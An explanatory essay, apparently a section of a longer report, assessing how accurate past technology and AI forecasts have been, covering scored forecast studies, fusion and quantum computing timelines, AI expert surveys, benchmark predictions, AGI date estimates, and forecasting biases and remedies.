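Vague wording is the most obvious difficulty in scoring old forecasts. A 1964 forecast predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, the early internet may qualify, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. Muehlhauser contrasts this with a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check. A hit rate for vague forecasts depends partly on how generous the judges are. Albright's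 judges, for example, differed greatly in how many of the hundred innovations they thought had happened.

Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check, because the figures were never collected or two sources disagree. Mullins found 761 forecasts that were clear enough to assess, but could establish the outcome of only 435, of which 35% were right. The success rate for all 761 would be 20% if the remaining forecasts were all wrong and 63% if they were all right. Neither extreme is likely, but the unchecked forecasts could easily change the rate by several points, particularly if forecasts are harder to verify when the predicted event failed to happen without anyone recording it.

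Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration or say whether a hit rate of 50% is good or bad. Kott and Perconti had to discard one author's extensive discussion of uncertainty to get statements they could mark true or false. Scoring forecasts this way is unfair to forecasters who were open about their doubts.

Hit rates also don't measure how hard the predictions were. A forecaster can score 100% by predicting only things that are almost certain. Muehlhauser would like to compare each set of forecasts with a simple alternative made at the same time, such as a poll of educated people or a straight line through past data, but almost nobody made one. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener's 80% hit rate for computers reflects a good understanding of computers or predictions that were fairly obvious in 1967.

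The forecasters often had little reason to try hard for accuracy. Muehlhauser found that nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range studies seems to have checked the forecasts later. A panel member who expects never to hear about a forecast again may give a date that sounds interesting. Researchers also seldom compared methods in controlled experiments, so a difference in accuracy between experts and trend extrapolation may come from the questions each was used to answer. Muehlhauser adds that the old exercises may have little in common with the forecasts funders make today.

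Choosing which old forecasts to discuss also introduces a selection effect. Muehlhauser notes that writers list a few prescient forecasts or a few disasters, depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works. The large studies reduce this problem by taking many forecasts from each document, but someone still chose the documents. Open Philanthropy picked its 17 documents partly for analytical rigour, and a report has to be fairly well known to still be available fifty years later. Forecasts by people who have been forgotten were probably worse on average, though this is hard to test.

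### Newer attempts at scoring

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by writing down precise forecasts with probabilities and scoring them later under rules fixed in advance, but they have rarely done so. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) looks for examples in the related task of predicting which research topics will grow, and identifies only one line of work, by Klavans and Boyack, that scored its forecasts against an outside standard.

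In 2020 Klavans and Boyack forecast growth three years ahead for about 100,000 groups of related scientific papers. Their standard was a *critical success index* of at least 25%. The index is the number of topics correctly forecast to take off, divided by the number that were forecast to take off, did take off, or both. Unlike Kott and Perconti's score, this index penalises missed topics as well as false alarms. The forecasts met the standard in six of nine scientific domains. Klavans and Boyack also named ten topics that they expected to grow exceptionally after 2018 and promised to score them once data for 2021 were available, but *Sealed bets* reports no sign that the scores were published.

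More information doesn't always improve a statistical model's forecasts. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tests models that estimate the chance that a technology's frontier will advance in a given year, using 2,393 predictions per model for 2005 to 2023. One model used four facts about past advances, and a larger one added twenty indicators about the products on the market. In most years the larger model was worse at ranking which technologies would advance, and when it gave a high probability, advances happened less often than it predicted. A forecaster who reads everything about a field may likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

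### Energy costs, fusion and quantum computers

Energy technology is one of the few areas where researchers have compared expert forecasts with trend extrapolation on the same quantities. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares both kinds of forecast with the actual costs of six technologies in 2019. The expert forecasts came from earlier surveys, and the models extrapolated past falls in cost as a function of either time or the amount produced. The models were more accurate overall, but both methods overestimated costs for nearly every technology.

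So experts are not always too optimistic. These forecasts were about how fast manufacturers would make products that already worked cheaper. Governments then supported these products more strongly than past data suggested, and production grew.

Fusion power, by contrast, has taken longer than forecast. ITER, a reactor that 35 countries are building in France, is supposed to show that a magnetically confined plasma can produce far more heat than is needed to keep it hot. The project has repeatedly postponed its official date for first plasma, when the reactor is first switched on.

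| Year of the plan | First plasma due | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 years |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 years |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 years |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 years |

The date slipped by 18 years over 18 years of planning and building. This overstates the delay a little, because the latest plan starts with a more complete machine than the earlier ones did. The causes were mostly practical, including defects in large components, the pandemic and the difficulty of coordinating suppliers in many countries. Physicists had operated smaller reactors of the same type for decades.

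Managers of the National Ignition Facility in California, which compresses fuel with lasers, aimed to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012. Ignition means that fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the target. The lasers worked, but the fuel did not behave as computer simulations had predicted. The facility reached ignition in December 2022, about ten years late.

The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, has fallen. Quantum computers calculate with the quantum states of particles or circuits, and their basic units are called *qubits*. Gidney and Ekerå estimated in 2019 that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. He assumed hardware of similar quality, so the reduction of more than twentyfold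 in qubits came from better methods of calculation and error correction. If the number of qubits in the largest machine doubled every two years, this reduction would bring the date forward by almost nine years, and a forecaster who had only extended the hardware trend would have missed it.

In 2015 the cryptography researcher Michele Mosca gave a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key encryption by 2026, and a one-in-two chance by 2031. Nobody is publicly known to have done it. If that is still true at the end of 2026, the first forecast will have a good Brier score of 0.02, but so would almost any forecast that gave a low probability. The second will score 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasts stated as probabilities can be scored, but two are far too few to show whether the forecaster is any good.

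### Scaling a known method and solving an open problem

Sandberg and Bostrom expected that, for brain emulation, engineering would be easier to forecast than discovery, and computing would be easiest. Scored studies of other technologies partly support this. Among Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, forecasts about computers and communication were the most accurate. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why. In Kott and Perconti's military forecasts, 38 about gathering and processing information had an average accuracy score of 0.87, while 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. If the two groups had been equally predictable, the chance of a gap that large would have been 0.4% counting half-right forecasts as successes, or 3.5% counting them as failures.

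However, these studies separated information technology from all other technologies, rather than known methods from open problems. The military group with the lowest average score, 0.50, was weapons that fire at visible targets. It included lasers and electromagnetic guns, whose physics was well understood in the 1990s. The hard part was the engineering needed to make powerful ones small enough to carry.

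ITER also doesn't fit a simple division between engineering and science, because its designers were scaling up a known method and were still at least as late as the physicists who were trying to achieve ignition. Computer chips and solar panels have an advantage over a huge reactor beyond settled science, because manufacturers make millions of them, learn from each generation and sell them to customers who pay for the next. Albright's explanation for the success of the computer forecasts relies on the same cycle of falling costs and growing use. A better division may therefore be between technologies with a long, commercially supported trend and those without one.

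The evidence for that version is moderate. Forecasts made in different decades by different people support it, as does the energy comparison, in which experts and models answered the same questions. But a trend helps forecasters only while it continues, and nobody kept a list of the trends that forecasters trusted but that later stopped. There is only weak evidence that timelines are harder to predict for open scientific problems than for difficult engineering. It consists mainly of single cases, and people who know that a project failed are likely to decide that its science was unsolved.

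Mullins's team kept a database of its forecasts and outcomes that could be used to test this distinction. Readers who hadn't seen the outcomes could sort the 128 technology forecasts by whether they required a discovery or only more or cheaper versions of something that already worked. If the forecasts that required a discovery were much less accurate than others looking similarly far ahead, that would support the distinction. With 128 forecasts, only a large difference would be detectable, but a smaller one would be of little use for planning.

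Kahn and Wiener's list is unevenly optimistic, in roughly the way that can make computing look like the bottleneck when it isn't. Someone planning a project in 1967 that needed both cheap worldwide communication and human hibernation would have found both on the list of very likely innovations, but only cheap worldwide communication arrived.

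## How accurate have experts been about AI milestones?

Many predictions of when AI would reach a milestone have come due in the past few years, so researchers can check them, which they can't yet do with forecasts of brain emulation. In 2016, AI experts predicted fairly well how many tasks on a list AI would be able to do by 2023. Since then, experts have more often underestimated than overestimated AI's scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test problems. Forecasts of general AI, a system that can do nearly everything people can, have no comparable record because the early predictions failed and most later ones haven't come due.

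### Predicted dates since 1950

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. Predictions were often fifty years apart, but the most common was that human-level AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had put human-level AI a similar number of years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from both non-expert predictions and past failures.

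The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public dataset had no column for expertise. The 62 "expert" predictions were probably those based on an expert's intuition rather than on a model or an argument. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

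| Who made the prediction | Share 10 to 25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups look different. Even after the correction, predictions still tend to place AI about twenty years away, mainly those from futurists and people who work on general AI. If people in every decade say that AI is twenty years away, most of them must be wrong, because at most one decade's prediction can be right.

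The dataset probably leans towards early dates, since people who make public statements predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. There is little support for the popular theory that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could test fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

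### Thirty-two tasks from the 2016 survey

Surveys avoid some of the selection bias in public statements and can cover specific tasks. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), machine-learning researchers estimated how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to try. Levermore (2023) scored 32 of these tasks in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. Because the definition gives laboratories a year to do the task, he checked the forecasts for the first five and a half years.

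| Chance the experts gave | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Levermore estimated that the experts expected about nine successes, and he counted ten. He thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15, partly because laboratories may have kept some successes private. The experts' Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who gives every task a 50% chance.

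The experts predicted the number of tasks well, but they were much less successful at predicting which tasks would come first. A forecaster who expected nine successes and gave all 32 tasks the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts. Levermore tested the order by randomly reassigning the experts' forecasts among the tasks. His reassignment scored 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest. But he tried only one reassignment, and the average score over all possible ones is about 0.27. About one in nine scores at least as well as the experts' actual forecasts.

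Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. The experts gave an even chance that within ten years AI would answer open-ended questions well, and it could do so by 2023. They also gave an even chance that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds within four years, but by 2023 it still hadn't. Because forecasts can be too late for some tasks and too early for others, they can also put the tasks in the wrong order.

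It's also hard to tell whether the experts' dates were too early or too late overall. Levermore calculated that the score would have been worse if every wait had been 1.5 times longer (0.27) or shorter by the same factor (0.29), but he rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one in the survey. Interpolating between the survey's dates instead gives about 0.22 for the experts' own forecasts, 0.23 for the longer waits and 0.25 for the shorter ones. With only 32 tasks, these differences are too small to rule out that the experts were much too optimistic.

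A few disputed judgements could also change the result. In the forum version, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore notes that he changed his mind about two tasks, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The whole change came from one of them, explaining a computer's game play concisely. The other was winning at the strategy game StarCraft, which the experts had given a 50% chance, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the task is achieved. Readers also disagreed about whether AI could already earn high marks for a high-school essay. Counting that task as achieved would raise the score to 0.24, hardly better than giving every task a 50% chance.

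Scoring the forecasts again now would be a stronger test. Ten years have passed since the survey, and for 28 of the 32 tasks, the year by which the experts gave AI an even chance of success has arrived.

### Did experts expect the benchmark scores?

Benchmark results are less open to dispute than claims that AI can do a task, and a long series of scores gives forecasters a trend to extend. In a 1995 textbook, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly extrapolated that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats this as an exception among AI forecasts, most of which had much vaguer targets. Russell and Norvig were also forecasting only two years ahead.

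In recent years, experts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting, and specialists in various global risks. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to four AI results that occurred, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

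| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

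Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. The four errors are not independent, because much the same improvement in language models led to all four results, so someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong every time.

The experts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters about AI because experts expect more progress in their own field, which helps when the field moves fast, rather than because they knew more about AI. On climate technology, experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy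 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Individual participants from both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly or events that rarely happen.

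The Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

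GPT-5.2 was tested on problems from the third quarter of 2025. Later problems may be harder, but under the question's rules the 2026 result can no longer be below 33%. The section had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would get five or more right about 5% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation but can't be ruled out. According to a note below the Institute's post, earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, but none had solved more than one.

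The panel may have been too cautious again in spring 2026, when it forecast results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. Task length means the time a human expert would need. When the survey began, the best model could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

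The same experts gave 2030 as the median date for reaching eight hours, and the superforecasters gave 2028. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings beyond the Mythos result, so AI would reach it in autumn 2027 even if the length doubled only once a year.

### Forecasts that were close, or too fast

People who expect rapid progress came closer on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey by AI Digest, a website that tracks AI, which asked 421 people to forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

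| Measure | Value given when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
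| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% soon after the survey opened, and the organisers added the new figure, which gave the forecasters some help. The revenue forecast had the largest error in dollars. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. But many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning expected revenue to double or triple, so even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

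Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes AI taking over AI research and then rapidly surpassing people. When its writers compared it with events, they estimated progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later nearer 75%. Something the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three years at 65% of its pace, or two years and eight months at 75%.

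The panel's experts underestimated progress on several benchmarks, while the scenario's writers overestimated it over roughly the same period. Either record alone could mislead a reader about AI forecasters in general.

### Dates for general AI

AI Impacts has repeated its survey several times, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* used nearly the same questions as the earlier rounds. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe it as the largest survey of its kind, with 2,778 researchers. Its main forecast is the year by which respondents collectively gave a 50% chance of *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that outperform people at every task.

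| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 2042 | 18 years |

Nobody can score these forecasts yet because none of the dates has arrived. But the combined forecast moved 18 years earlier in little more than two years, which is a reason to distrust its precision. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the dates also depend on analysts' judgement calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. A shift as small as the last one, from 2047 to 2042, is therefore informative only if the analysts treated both sets of answers the same way.

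Forecasters on Metaculus, by contrast, recently pushed back their dates for general AI. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's estimates had earlier shortened from about 50 years to about five. But between August 2025 and July 2026, the median date for "weakly general AI", which Metaculus defines by a set of capability tests, moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. The forecasters evidently came to think that 2027 was too early, even as models were beating experts' expectations on some benchmarks. The change doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was wrong.

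Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts leaders of AI companies, who predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which gives later dates. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because half of the experts' 80% falls before 2050, their figures imply about a 40% chance by then.

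He also reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance of the panel's scenario for rapid AI progress by 2030. This figure came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which misdescribed it and then corrected the description after criticism. According to the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert who was sure that progress would be slow could still give a figure like that if they expected some colleagues to disagree about what had happened.

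Predictions that general AI will not arrive soon have been accurate, but they were often easy to make. When the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage scored his own short-range forecasts, he used the word "freebie" for his 95% confidence that human-level AI would not appear. He did worse on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, giving a 70% chance to superhuman play that did not happen in time.

### Why a benchmark record transfers only weakly

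Suppose general AI arrives $L$ years after AI reaches a certain benchmark score, and AI reaches that score in year $B$. The date of general AI is then

$$T = B + L$$

A forecaster's errors might have standard deviations of one year for $B$ and 15 years for $L$. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of $T$ is $\sqrt{1^2+15^2}$, or about 15.03 years. Knowing $B$ exactly would reduce it only to 15 years.

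A bad record of forecasting benchmarks is not much more informative. If AI reaches a score two years earlier than expected, the forecast for general AI moves two years earlier, which is a small change when forecasts are decades apart. The surprise matters more if it also changes the forecaster's beliefs about $L$, for example by showing that AI learns new skills more easily than they had thought.

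Much of the disagreement about general AI is about $L$. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, whose median date for general AI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who argues that it is decades away. They differ mainly over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards general AI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were about equally accurate. Their accuracy on benchmarks therefore doesn't show whose date for general AI is better.

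Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. Those views depend on the same kind of long-range judgement as forecasts of when general AI will arrive.

One reason $L$ is so uncertain is that benchmark problems are tidier than real work. As Epoch AI notes, RE-Bench was designed to measure progress in automating AI research, but its problems give quick feedback and rarely require doing several tasks at once. Real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Benchmarks also become less informative over time. According to Sarma and colleagues, models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release, and some models have already seen the test questions in training. A forecaster can therefore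 correctly predict a perfect score without knowing what the AI will be able to do.

General AI also has to meet many requirements, so its date depends on the one that takes longest. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A forecaster could be accurate about programming and mathematics and still not know which occupation will take AI longest to master. The physical tasks in the 2016 survey were folding laundry, beating a person in a five-kilometre race and assembling any LEGO set, and by Levermore's count AI had managed none of them by February 2023. Slow progress on such tasks wouldn't delay general AI as the panel defines it, but it would delay high-level machine intelligence as defined in AI Impacts' surveys, which requires machines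 to be better than humans at everything.

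## Why do expert timelines go wrong, and how can they be corrected?

The wording of a survey question can move experts' dates by decades. In the AI Impacts surveys, some researchers gave a date for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every *task*, and others for the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. In all four surveys, the second date was more than fifty years later than the first, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

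| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 date for occupations, 122 years ahead, comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The dates for 2022 and 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The newest dates come from a Hungarian press report, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

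Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may also have estimated when the machines would be adopted, though the question asked only when they would be feasible. Before dating full automation, respondents also dated four particular jobs and then named one that they expected to be among the last automated. This makes people think about the slowest job, the bottleneck that sets the date for full automation, while a question about "every task" may call to mind a typical task. If that explains the gap, the later date is better considered, but the surveys didn't test this.

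Asking for a year also gives earlier dates than asking for a probability. In 2023, half the respondents named the years by which machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task. The others gave the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. The combined forecast put the 50% chance 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. The raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, differ just as much. The median respondent in the first group expected a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent in the second put the chance over the same period at only 30%.

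Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. Adamczewski also combines the forecasts for tasks and occupations, which moves the date for a 50% chance to 2073, though he is only moderately confident that this is an improvement. He found that the earlier date, for tasks, had received far more publicity.

Question wording does little harm to a ranking if every forecast uses the same wording, because the resulting error is mostly shared. Comparing dates from different surveys is riskier. If one survey asked what year better microscopes would arrive and another asked how likely better neuron models were by a given year, the difference in wording alone could put the neuron models last.

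### Can forecasters learn from experience?

Experts in some fields make excellent quick judgements. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give the example of nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition and Klein its successes, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick, clear feedback, to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

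Long-range technology forecasting meets the first condition in some areas. The steady fall in the cost of computing was a reliable cue in 1967, and forecasts about computers did well. It's harder to name a cue that would show how long researchers will take to understand a synapse. Kahneman and Klein judge long-term political forecasting to be close to hopeless, because experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Technology forecasts have a better but very uneven record.

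The second condition is almost never met. A nurse sees many sick infants and soon learns which had an infection, but a scientist who starts making 20-year forecasts at 30 gets the first result at 50. By retirement at 65, the scientist will have results only for forecasts made before 45. Even then the feedback may be unclear, as with the 1964 forecasts whose meaning nobody can now establish.

Scientists can still have expertise in their own field. A neuroscientist may be very good at judging whether next month's experiment will work, because hundreds of earlier experiments gave quick feedback. Kahneman and Klein use the term *fractionated expertise* for being skilled at some tasks in a profession but not others, and think that most professionals have it. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature better than hail. Experts and others can easily mistake skill at short-range prediction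 for skill at long-range prediction.

An expert's confidence doesn't help to tell accurate judgments from inaccurate ones. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how they would do. Reports from the training school showed his assessments were almost worthless, but he continued to feel certain.

### Planning, selection and money

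The planning fallacy, in which people plan as if earlier delays won't recur, may explain some dates that were too early. The schedules for the fusion reactor ITER are a good example, since later planners knew how far earlier plans had slipped. But ITER's managers were planning their own project, while most people who answer technology surveys are predicting when other people will finish their work. The planning fallacy also can't explain why experts expected solar power to stay expensive or AI benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. Adding a standard delay to every expert date would have made those forecasts worse.

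Another possible cause is that optimists are more likely to enter a field. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes an earlier survey in which groups working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave the earliest dates for it. A sample with many people from these groups will have an early median. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), of the 170 people who answered a survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, 72 came from a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the hundred most cited researchers in AI.

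Organisers can reduce selection among the people they invite. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues described the subject only vaguely in their emails and offered $50. They got replies from 15% of working addresses and found no sign that non-response had changed the results much. Their checks can't show whether pessimists had avoided a career in AI. Selection can also make forecast dates too late. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where the organisers look for names. This would make the survey's dates too late if those researchers expect faster progress than academics do.

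AGI researchers may predict early dates because they know something that others don't, so the dates alone don't show that they are biased. Scoring their forecasts that have already come due would help to settle this, though accuracy on short-term forecasts doesn't guarantee accuracy on long-term ones.

The evidence that the need for funding biases forecasts is weaker still. Henry Markram and Eon Systems both needed money when they made their claims about brain emulation, but sincere optimists could have said the same things. Researchers could distinguish financial motives from optimism by comparing people's public forecasts with their anonymous ones, since anonymity removes most of the financial motive but not the optimism. The closest existing evidence is that public predictions about AI tend to give earlier dates than similar people give in surveys. That fits a financial motive, but it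 would also happen if confident people were more willing to speak in public.

### Do forecasters expect to live to see it?

Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect a breakthrough just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 AI predictions they tested, 12 fell within five years before or after the end of the predictor's expected lifespan. That is about what chance would produce, since a ten-year window would contain a fifth of the predictions, or 11, if their dates were spread evenly over the next fifty years.

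A weaker version of the theory is only that forecasters choose dates within their lifetimes. Many do, but a 45-year-old who expects to reach 80 can put a breakthrough anywhere in the next 35 years without thinking about death. Many others choose dates they can't expect to live to see. In Armstrong's corrected data, 22% of AI predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. In the 2024 survey, the median neuroscientist put human brain emulation in 2125, when nearly all the respondents will be dead.

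A better test would compare forecasters of different ages. If the wish to survive affects the dates they predict, a 70-year-old should expect a shorter wait than a 30-year-old in the same field.

### Which remedies have worked, and how far ahead?

Averaging many forecasts is one of the best-supported ways to correct expert timelines, but the evidence covers only short-range forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median forecast beat a typical participant's on questions that were all due to be settled within three years.

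Averaging works best when forecasters make unrelated mistakes. If each has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$, the average of $n$ forecasts has an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{n}}$$

If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 30 years, averaging 25 independent forecasts cuts it to 6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the forecasters all read the same papers, the average still has a standard deviation of 21.6 years, and a million forecasters would only reduce it to 21.2. Organisers therefore gain more from a few forecasters with different training than from hundreds with the same training.

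The method of averaging matters too. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, one of 1% and 10%, the other of 0.1% and 10%. Their ordinary averages are almost the same, at 5.5% and 5.05%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 3.2% and 1.0%, so the extreme forecast has more influence. That helps if the extreme forecast deserves trust and hurts if it's merely overconfident. He also compared how such methods change the AI dates, but that comparison can't show which method is more accurate.

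Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested trend extrapolation on more technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using the past costs of 53 technologies. They used *hindcasting*, which means forecasting from only the data available up to some past year and comparing the forecasts with what happened. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. From this model they derived a formula for how large the errors should be at each horizon, and it worked well across technologies and horizons.

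A simplified version, in which each year's shock is independent of the last, shows why errors grow. Let $k$ be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, $m$ the number of years of past data and $\tau$ the number of years ahead. The standard deviation of the forecast error is then

$$k\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

The first term comes from the $\tau$ shocks still to come. The second comes from measuring the trend imperfectly, an error that the forecaster repeats in every future year. Suppose a cost falls by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of the same size and 20 years of data. The date at which it reaches a chosen level will be uncertain by roughly 4 years at a horizon of 10 years, 6 years at 20 and 11 years at 40. With only 5 years of data, the error at 20 years rises from 6 years to 10. (Farmer and Lafond's full model also lets a shock carry over into the next year, which enlarges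 the errors if surprises tend to repeat.)

For brain emulation, this method suits computing and perhaps the cost of scanning. It can't predict when researchers will be able to interpret the scans, because interpretation has no price to extrapolate. The 53 technologies all had cost records, so the result may not apply to inventions that never reached the market.

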